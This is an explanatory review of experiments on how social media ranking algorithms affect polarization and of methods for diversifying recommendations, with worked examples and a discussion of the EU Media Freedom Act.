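A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency changes, the ranked feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts for every 59 in the ranked feed. If the changes cut the ranked feed's number by 24% for the last 51 of the trial's 91 days, it would have been about 68 without them. The two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, so the true figure could be quite different.

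*Science*, which had published the original paper, printed the objection with a reply from the original researchers. They had already warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly said it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed this widely. Readers needed to know that the system changed halfway through the study, and the researchers' general warning didn't include this.

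The objection weakens the finding about untrustworthy content more than the finding about opinions. The emergency changes probably widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two feeds, and people's opinions still did not diverge. But the changes may also have removed some of the most inflammatory posts from the ranked feed. If so, the trial compared the chronological feed with a milder ranking than Facebook normally used, and is weaker evidence about the effects of its normal ranking.

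### Slanted suggestions on a test site

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site to avoid the problem of a changing platform. The site looked like YouTube and carried real YouTube videos. In four experiments on two political issues, nearly 9,000 people watched videos and chose what to see next from a list of suggestions. The researchers altered YouTube's real suggestions so that some people got a balanced list and others got a slanted one that imitated a filter bubble or a "rabbit hole" leading towards more partisan videos.

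The slanted suggestions had no consistent effect on people's policy views. This is evidence against the idea that a few partisan suggestions can radicalise an ordinary viewer. But the researchers manipulated only roughly 14 recommendations per person (about 130,000 in all), and a regular YouTube user may see that many on one screen.

Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof now lies with people who claim that algorithms polarize. That seems fair for claims about quick, widespread effects, but less so for effects that build up over years of viewing or occur only in a small number of susceptible people, since the researchers say their experiments can't rule out either.

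### Turning X's ranking on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found an effect that the Meta trials could not have shown because of their design. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked "For You" feed, which was the default, and a chronological "Following" feed. Of the 4,965 users in the study, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers, working without X's involvement, randomly assigned each user to either feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

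In one experiment, some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched to the ranked feed. In the other, some of the 3,759 people who had been using the ranked feed switched to the chronological feed. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Chronological throughout | Ranking switched on | Ranked throughout | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts Republican issues first (average score) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
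| Calls investigations into Trump unacceptable (%) | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment (%) | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

People who switched the ranking on gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became more critical of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The 4.7-point rise in the first row is a change in the average score. Each person's score appears to move in steps of a third (about 33 points), so the rise is equivalent to about 14 people in 100 moving up one step.

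When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, the shift towards conservative positions was 0.12 standard deviations (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21). The ranking changed some people's opinions, but not which party they supported or how they felt about the other party, as measured by an index of partisanship and affective polarization.

Switching the ranking off did not undo any of this. The last two columns of the table are nearly the same, and none of the differences is significant. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Those who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. When people switch the ranking off, they still follow the accounts they found through it, so posts from those accounts still appear in the chronological feed.

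The researchers checked this by looking at the chronological feeds that people would have seen at the end of the trial. The share of posts from conservative accounts in these feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had used the ranked feed during the trial than for those who had used the chronological feed throughout. This difference is large, but its size is uncertain because it comes from the minority of participants who installed a browser extension.

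Followed accounts may not explain the whole asymmetry. Nobody in the trial switched the ranking on and then off again. The people who switched it off had been using it before the trial, and they may differ from the people who had chosen a chronological feed. The chronological users were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

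The table still fits their explanation quite well. After seven weeks, people who had switched the ranking on gave nearly the same answers as people who had used it all along, as one would expect if the ranking's effect builds up within weeks and then levels off.

The shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%, but their feeds were still mostly liberal.

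The study also doesn't show that X set out to favour conservatives. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. But posts in the ranked feed also had almost five times as many likes on average. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the ranking promotes whatever political content draws the most engagement, which on X at that time happened to be conservative. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company.

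### Moving hostile posts

Switching between two complete feeds changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a study of 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 that later appeared in *Science*. A browser extension sent each person's "For You" feed to a language model, which scored political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight.

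After three days with no changes, the trial ran for a week as two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the person's own politics, and people saw 23% more. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

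People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the trial 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. About three-quarters of participants did not notice that the extension affected their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

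Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming and 0.2 to 4.8 degrees for the cooling. Oddly, removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a quarter more. The added posts may have been more provocative than usual, or chance may have made one effect look too large or the other too small. The results are better evidence that hostile posts affect people's feelings than of how large the effect is.

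The researchers compare the shifts to about three years' rise in affective polarization in the United States. That comparison makes a two-degree shift sound more lasting than the trial can show. The trial measured people's feelings the day after the week ended, and Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the effect persists. Some effects had already faded by the final survey. Hostile posts increased the anger and sadness people reported in short mood surveys in the feed, but not in the final survey, which covered their emotions over the past week.

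### Trials of alternative rankings

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether effects like these last for months and appear on other platforms. The organisers invited researchers to propose rankings that might reduce conflict, had experts choose three of them, and added two of their own. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report the results for 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer between September 2024 and February 2025. A browser extension gave each person either the platform's usual ranking or one of the five alternatives:

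- One moved constructive posts up, such as those showing compassion or careful reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved insults and outrage down.
- A third replaced some political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable.
- A fifth added articles from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings.

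Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, as they became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's trial, but that figure is only the change in warmth towards the other party. The comparable change here is less than 1.5 degrees, because part of the 1.5 came from people cooling towards their own party.

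The rankings did not detectably change support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. Even the ranking that added news articles did not make people better informed, but it was one of only two that significantly reduced polarization on their own, by 0.044 SD. The other, which moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down, reduced it by 0.042 SD. The version that only moved constructive posts up had no significant effect, but these two versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the trial doesn't establish that demoting hostile posts caused the reduction.

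All five estimates pointed towards less polarization, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that many kinds of change could work. This agreement is weaker evidence than five separate trials would be, because all five groups shared one control group. If the control group became slightly more polarized by chance, every ranking would look helpful. The researchers also tested ten main outcomes, so one significant result at the usual 5% level warrants some caution.

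Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar across groups, which makes the comparison between them more reliable, but the result applies only to people willing to keep such an extension for months. The trial probably understates the effect a platform could have, because it didn't change the feeds on people's phones.

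Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms under these rankings, by 0.038 SD. Most of this decline came from the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Time use changed very little. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge titled its announcement *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which fits X better than Facebook or Reddit.

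The Bluesky trial mentioned earlier, in which a less toxic feed preserved people's enjoyment, also examined what people believe about others. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* compared that feed, which gave less weight to politically extreme users, with an engagement-based feed and a chronological one among American partisans around the 2024 election. Northwestern University reports that the engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and other contentious content. The researchers argue that such content distorts people's idea of how others normally talk about politics and makes the two parties seem more hostile to each other than they are. A feed could have this effect without changing a person's own opinions.

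### Why the results differ

The trials lasted for very different periods, but the table shows that length alone doesn't explain their results.

| Trial | Length of the change | What changed | Feelings towards the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1 week | fewer hostile political posts | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | ranking switched on or off | no detectable change |
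| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | ranking switched off | no detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | fewer like-minded sources | no detectable change |
| Stray and colleagues | 3 to 4 months before the final survey | more constructive posts or news | gap 1.5 degrees smaller |

The kind of content seems to matter more. The trials that changed people's feelings selected posts by their content or the quality of their source, while the others selected them by date, the author's politics or X's usual ranking. Demoting like-minded sources on Facebook removed only about one uncivil post a day. Piccardi's participants saw 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, so the reduced group saw around 15 fewer hostile posts a day. The two trials defined hostility differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

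Switching from a ranked to a chronological feed cut uncivil content on Facebook by almost half, but uncivil posts made up only about 3% of the ranked feed. The switch also showed people more political and untrustworthy posts. If these changes affect people's feelings in opposite directions, their effects could partly cancel out.

A change in ranking can also do less to change political opinions on a platform where people see few political posts. Political posts were about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. They were about half of the posts in Gauthier's data and 32% of what Piccardi's participants saw on X, although Piccardi's sample excluded people who saw almost none.

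The direction of the switch helps reconcile the Meta trial of the chronological feed with Gauthier's results. Facebook and Instagram users had the ranked feed by default, so the trial could only switch it off, which made no difference on X either. Long exposure doesn't fix people's views permanently, though, because Piccardi's participants were also regular users of X's ranked feed and their views still changed. His extension demoted hostile posts even from accounts the person followed, whereas a chronological feed leaves those posts in place.

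Researchers can also miss a change by measuring the wrong outcome. Suppose conservatives average 70 on a scale of policy opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 100 (most conservative), and liberals average 30. If a feed moves everyone three points to the right, the averages become 73 and 33. The gap is still 40, so a measure of polarization based on it would miss the shift. On X, apparently only Republicans and Independents moved, which should widen the gap in opinions, but Gauthier and colleagues measured polarization by asking how warmly people felt towards each party. If they had asked only about that, they would have reported no political effect.

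People may also change their minds more quickly about a recent event than about a party they have supported for decades, which fits the shifts in opinion on Ukraine and the Trump investigations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because feelings towards the other party are thought to be among the hardest attitudes to change, and those of Piccardi's participants changed within a week.

Switching on Twitter's ranking did not increase affective polarization in Gauthier's trial, which is hard to explain. A few months earlier, in early 2023, Milli's participants felt worse about the other side after reading the tweets that the ranking chose, and Piccardi's trial also suggests that hostile posts have this effect. Milli's participants answered immediately after reading each tweet, so the reaction may fade with time. People who had chosen a chronological feed may also have already followed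 plenty of hostile accounts, in which case the ranking would have added little.

A trial could test the asymmetry directly by assigning new users to a ranked or chronological feed from their first day, then switching some of the ranked group to the chronological feed after a few months. If opinions persist because of the accounts people follow, resetting the follow lists of half the people who switch should move their views back towards those of the chronological group. None of the trials here did this. All of them also finished before X released its Grok-based ranking code in January 2026, so they can't show whether X's current feed changes opinions, or in which direction.

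## Can recommenders widen exposure, and do people accept it?

Recommenders can widen what people see, and people sometimes use a feed more after it becomes more varied. But clicks can fall sharply when a system sacrifices a lot of relevance for variety. Most live tests have also measured variety by topic or category, not viewpoint.

### Avoiding repetition

Two reports of the same event usually get similar scores, so a system that scores items one at a time tends to list them together. In 1998, Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization*, described a reporter researching airline disasters whose search returns more than thirty documents about one crash before it reaches any other. Their remedy, maximal marginal relevance, builds the list one item at a time. The next item is the one with the highest value of

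$$\lambda \, \text{Rel}(i) - (1-\lambda) \max_{j \in S} \text{Sim}(i,j)$$

where $\text{Rel}(i)$ is the item's relevance, $S$ is the set of items already chosen, and the last term is the item's similarity to whichever of them it most resembles. If $\lambda$ is 1, the list is in ordinary order of relevance. If it is 0, only difference counts.

Suppose a local news app has four articles and sets $\lambda$ to 0.5. Two of them report the same council vote for a new road and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The third gives the residents' case against the road and has a similarity of 0.4 to each report. The fourth is about football and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others.

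| Article | Relevance | First pick | Second pick | Third pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the vote | 0.90 | **0.45** | – | – |
| Second report of the vote | 0.85 | 0.43 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Residents' case | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | **0.10** |
| Football | 0.50 | 0.25 | **0.20** | – |

Ranking by relevance alone would have put both reports of the vote at the top. The formula drops the second report, as intended, but it also puts football ahead of the residents' case, because football has less in common with the vote. The formula widens the range of viewpoints only if its similarity measure takes viewpoint into account.

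A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a whole set of items at once. For two items with relevance $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $s$, the score is

$$(q_1 q_2)^2 (1 - s^2)$$

The first report of the vote scores 0.11 when paired with the second report, 0.20 with football and 0.24 with the residents' case, so here the residents' case ranks above football. Each item is like an arrow whose length represents its relevance and whose direction represents its content. The score is the square of the area of the parallelogram with the two arrows as sides, which is large when both arrows are long and point in different directions. For larger sets, the score is the square of a volume.

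A service can draw sets of items at random, with higher-scoring sets more likely, or it can add one item at a time, choosing whichever keeps the set's score highest. *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity* (2017) made the second approach fast enough for live services. It also includes a version for long feeds that requires variety only among nearby items.

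YouTube tested a DPP on its home page. *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater, 2018) reports substantial short-term and long-term gains in engagement. According to Sigerson and colleagues, more people watched at least one video a day, and the gain grew over more than four months. The home page had probably been too repetitive for some viewers, who came back more often once it offered them more choice. But daily viewing is still a measure of engagement, and a home page can become more varied by adding videos about cookery and chess without adding any political views.

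### Matching someone's mix of interests

A varied list can still misrepresent a person's tastes. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A calibrated list of ten would contain about seven romance and three action films. A list ranked by predicted viewing may contain no action films, like the all-jazz list in the earlier example of a listener with a 55 to 45 preference.

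Steck used MovieLens data to show how this happens. The most popular action film's share of all action choices is about 2.1 times the tenth most popular romance film's share of all romance choices. But this viewer chooses romance 2.33 times as often as action, so even the tenth romance film is slightly more likely to be chosen than the top action film, and romance fills the list.

Steck's method picks the set of films $I$ with the highest value of

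$$(1-\lambda) \sum_{i \in I} s(i) \; - \; \lambda \sum_g p(g) \log \frac{p(g)}{\tilde{q}(g)}$$

Here $s(i)$ is the recommender's score for film $i$, $p(g)$ is genre $g$'s share of the viewer's history, and $\tilde{q}(g)$ is its share of the list, moved 1% of the way towards $p(g)$ so that a missing genre doesn't make the penalty infinite. For this viewer, the second sum is 1.13 if all ten films are romances. One action film cuts it to 0.15, a second to 0.03 and a third to zero. The method therefore puts much more weight on keeping an interest from disappearing than on getting its share exactly right.

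*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) shows that whether calibration sacrifices accuracy depends on how many of the recommended films the viewer can watch. Suppose the viewer is in the mood for romance on 70% of evenings and for action on the rest. Films in the wrong genre are worth nothing that evening, and films in the right genre vary in value around an average of 1. If the viewer could watch all ten films on a list, ten romances would be worth 7 on average, and a calibrated list of seven romances and three action films would be worth 5.8. But if the viewer watches only the best one, the ten romances are worth 2.05 on average and the calibrated list 2.37. In the paper's model of this second case, the calibrated list serves the viewer best.

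Calibration preserves the variety someone already has. Steck notes that it won't get a viewer out of a filter bubble, and suggests blending the viewer's own mix with one that includes every genre. Without the added genres, someone who has watched only romances will get only romances. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, warn that calibration can make such a viewer's list less varied.

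Of the 53 papers in their survey, 88% used only historical data and just one reports a live test. That test matched the popularity of recommended items to that of each user's past choices, and it promoted less popular items without reducing the click rate. The survey also describes an online study by Alves and colleagues, in which 500 people chose films from lists that included more low-budget and less popular titles. The lists changed what people chose without making the recommendations seem worse, but people noticed the difference only when the system explained it.

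### Live tests in news and culture

The Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten tested a small amount of personalisation with about 58,000 subscribers from 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024. Its editors placed the top four articles and a few others by hand. For the rest, half the subscribers got the usual ranking by popularity, recency and past clicks, and the other half got one in which predicted personal interest made up 20% of the score. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that readers clicked on 60% of the articles they saw with the personalised ranking, compared with 52% with the usual ranking. They also scrolled past fewer articles and clicked on 1.2% more.

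The articles shown and clicked were also spread slightly more evenly across the newspaper's sections. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for articles shown and from 0.552 to 0.542 for articles clicked. But the researchers pooled all the readers' data, so these figures measure aggregate diversity. Each reader may have seen fewer sections while readers came to differ more from one another, as happened with podcasts at Spotify.

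The figures also leave out the articles that editors placed by hand, so some of the extra clicks may have shifted from those articles. Holzleitner and colleagues describe a 2010 Google News trial where this seems to have happened. Better personalisation raised clicks on recommended stories by 30% but did not raise clicks on the home page as a whole.

The Dutch news service Blendle tested viewpoint diversity more directly in 2020. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) reports a two-week trial with 2,076 active users, who saw three suggestions below certain articles. For half of them, the system picked the most relevant articles on the topic. For the others, it used the formula from the council example with $\lambda$ set to 0, and measured difference by how articles framed the problem, its causes and its remedies. The first group averaged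 0.31 clicks per set of three suggestions, compared with 0.25 for the second.

That is a loss of about a fifth under the most extreme setting, which matched recommendations to the original article's topic but otherwise ignored their relevance to it. A milder setting might have greatly reduced the loss. In tests on stored articles, the lists with more varied viewpoints also drew on fewer publishers, so a rule that promotes one kind of diversity can reduce another.

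The largest loss of clicks was in the French government's pass Culture, a programme created to broaden young people's tastes. It gives people aged 15 to 20 credit to spend on books, cinema, theatre and other culture, and many spend it on things they already liked. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) tested two DPPs on the pass Culture app for ten days with about 400,000 users. The novelty score gives up to 6.5 points for categories, venues and genres that are new to the user.

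| | Click rate | Novelty of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recommender | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| DPP with personal relevance | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| DPP without personal relevance | 0.29% | 3.59 |

The first DPP raised novelty by 12% and cut clicks by 37%. If users were equally likely to click on familiar and unfamiliar suggestions, the total novelty of what they clicked fell by about 29%. They may have clicked more readily on new things, but the paper reports only the novelty of the app's recommendations, not of clicks or bookings. The researchers plan to give relevance more weight. That seems sensible, because the second DPP, which left out personal relevance, gained only 2% in novelty and lost another 14% of clicks.

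Aftenposten's old ranking gave nearly all the newspaper's readers the same popular stories, so adding personal relevance could increase both clicks and variety. The pass Culture app, by contrast, was already personalised, and its DPP chose 60 items from a pool of 1,000, so it often had to leave out suggestions that suited the user better.

### Building a recommender from published research

Academics can rarely run such trials because they have no readers of their own. To help with this, POPROX, a research platform funded by the US National Science Foundation, has sent subscribers a daily newsletter of Associated Press articles since January 2025. Researchers can test their own recommenders on subscribers who have agreed to take part.

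Higley and colleagues, who built it, found the literature less useful than they had expected. They could use a published model that predicts interest from headlines, trained on Microsoft's news data. But the model had no obvious way to include the topics subscribers said they wanted, and the team found no news research on combining such requests with clicks. They also found little guidance on placing an editor's top stories beside a personal selection, although news sites do this every day.

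Methods for increasing diversity have also been hard to combine with methods for other goals, such as fairness or reducing popularity bias. Researchers usually test one goal at a time. Most of these methods re-order the final list, so applying a second one may undo the effect of the first.

POPROX's newsletters contain only personalised selections, and its builders acknowledge that this could create filter bubbles, though the small daily supply of articles limits how far anyone can go into a single topic. Clicks are a poor measure of satisfaction because many subscribers read only the headlines, so the platform also sends a short weekly survey, which very few people answered at first. *Towards Multi-Aspect Diversification of News Recommendations Using Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a plan to use these surveys to test whether more diverse newsletters affect people's enjoyment and their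 fatigue with political news, but does not yet report results.

### Rewarding agreement across divides

Another way to widen exposure is to look for content that both sides value. Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. In the core method that X has published, the system models each rating as

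$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generous rater $u$ tends to be. The system infers a position for each rater ($f_u$) and each note ($f_n$) from patterns of agreement, without asking about anyone's politics. Their product captures a note's appeal to one side. What remains, $i_n$, is the note's own score, and the basic rule is that X shows a note if this score reaches about 0.4.

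Suppose the average rating is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and they fall into two camps at −1 and 1. Ninety people in the first camp rate a note helpful (1), and ten in the second rate it unhelpful (0), so its average rating is 0.9. To fit both camps, the system needs $0.4 + i_n - f_n = 1$ and $0.4 + i_n + f_n = 0$. This gives the note a score of $i_n = 0.1$, so X doesn't show it. A second note averages 0.8 in each camp. Its score is 0.4, so X shows it despite its lower average rating. The real system also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.

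This makes it hard for one camp to get a note published by numbers alone, but it also keeps most notes from appearing. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that X had left more than 90% of the notes written since 2021 unpublished. Some of these were poor or duplicates, but others may have been accurate notes on divisive subjects, where the two camps rarely agree.

Notes also tend to arrive late. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared. Over a post's lifetime, the reduction was a little over a tenth, because most of the reposting happened before the note appeared.

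Community Notes uses bridging to choose which corrections to show, which is a different task from ranking a whole feed. The bridging-style ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had no significant effect on polarization on its own. Bridging can also work against legitimate views that one side dislikes. For example, a ranking that required broad approval would hide early campaigners for an unpopular cause when they most needed to be heard.

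### Does it help to see the other side?

Showing people their opponents' views could do harm. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users in late 2017 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, but that change could easily have been due to chance.

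*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports a more encouraging result from Facebook. In early 2018, Levy invited a random selection of American users to follow four liberal or four conservative news outlets. People offered outlets from the other side ended up slightly less hostile to that side, but their political opinions did not detectably change. Facebook's ranking weakened the treatment by showing people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they followed both.

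These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bail and colleagues measured policy views, while Levy's positive result concerned feelings towards a party. Bail's participants were paid to see a daily stream of partisan messages, whereas Levy's could choose whether to follow each outlet and mostly saw news articles. People may learn something from a newspaper they usually avoid and still resent being told off by the other side's politicians.

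Later work makes a general backfire effect look unlikely. Guess and Coppock gave people evidence against their views in three large survey experiments and found no sign of backfire. Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020, and some of their beliefs and attitudes moved towards CNN's coverage, though most of the change faded after the payments stopped. Opinions stayed the same in the 2020 Facebook trial that raised the share of posts from opposing sources. Bail's result may still hold for the kind of content he used, since hostile political posts made people colder towards the other party in Piccardi's trial on X.

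Seeing opposing views can be useful even if it doesn't make people friendlier to the other side. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) cites psychological research in which exposure to diverse viewpoints improved critical thinking and problem solving. Someone about to vote on the new road can use the residents' arguments without coming to like the residents. The trials of feeds have mostly measured attitudes, so they provide little evidence about these benefits.

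### Who decides how varied a feed should be?

Someone must choose a setting for every method above, such as $\lambda$ or the target mix of genres. One objection is that platforms shouldn't make that choice for people who didn't ask for variety. If a platform added opposing posts to the feeds Milli's participants had asked for, it would be overriding their stated preference, and a company with billions of users would be deciding which opposing views deserve to be heard.

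Defenders of diversity can reply that no ranking is neutral. A platform that orders posts by predicted replies also chooses what people see without asking them, usually to earn revenue. This is a good answer to the claim that diversity is uniquely paternalistic, but it doesn't give a platform authority to pick a political balance. Steady click rates don't show that people consent, either. Alves's participants didn't notice the change in their lists until someone explained it, so a platform could alter what people see for political reasons and few would object, because few would know.

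Goldstein and Carbonell wanted users to set $\lambda$ themselves, with a low value for surveying a subject and a high one for going deeper. That would answer much of the objection, but few people change such settings, so someone still has to choose the default.

Newspapers have a stronger case for doing so than social platforms, because readers choose a newspaper partly for its editors' judgement. Aftenposten's editors decide which articles the algorithm may use and can override its rules. The team kept the personal part of the score at 20% because with a larger share, readers might have missed important news outside their usual interests.

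Public-service broadcasters go further, since the law often requires them to serve the whole public and offer a range of views. Swedish Radio, for example, has had editors grade news stories for importance and public-service value, and has used those grades to order stories in its app. This makes people answerable for the ranking. It also gives a publicly funded body influence over what citizens see, which is dangerous where the government controls the broadcaster.

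The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since 8 August 2025, addresses some of these risks. It requires EU countries to protect the independence of public-service media, which must impartially offer a range of information and opinions. Before very large platforms suspend or restrict a recognised news provider's content for breaking their rules, they must generally give the provider their reasons and 24 hours to reply. The Act doesn't set a target for how varied a feed should be, and the notice rule doesn't cover a story that ranks low because the system predicts few clicks.

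From 8 May 2027, the Act will also give people the right to change the default settings of devices and interfaces that control access to media services, such as the home screen of a smart television. A viewer will be able to move a public broadcaster's app to the front of that screen. The broadcaster will still decide the order of programmes inside the app.
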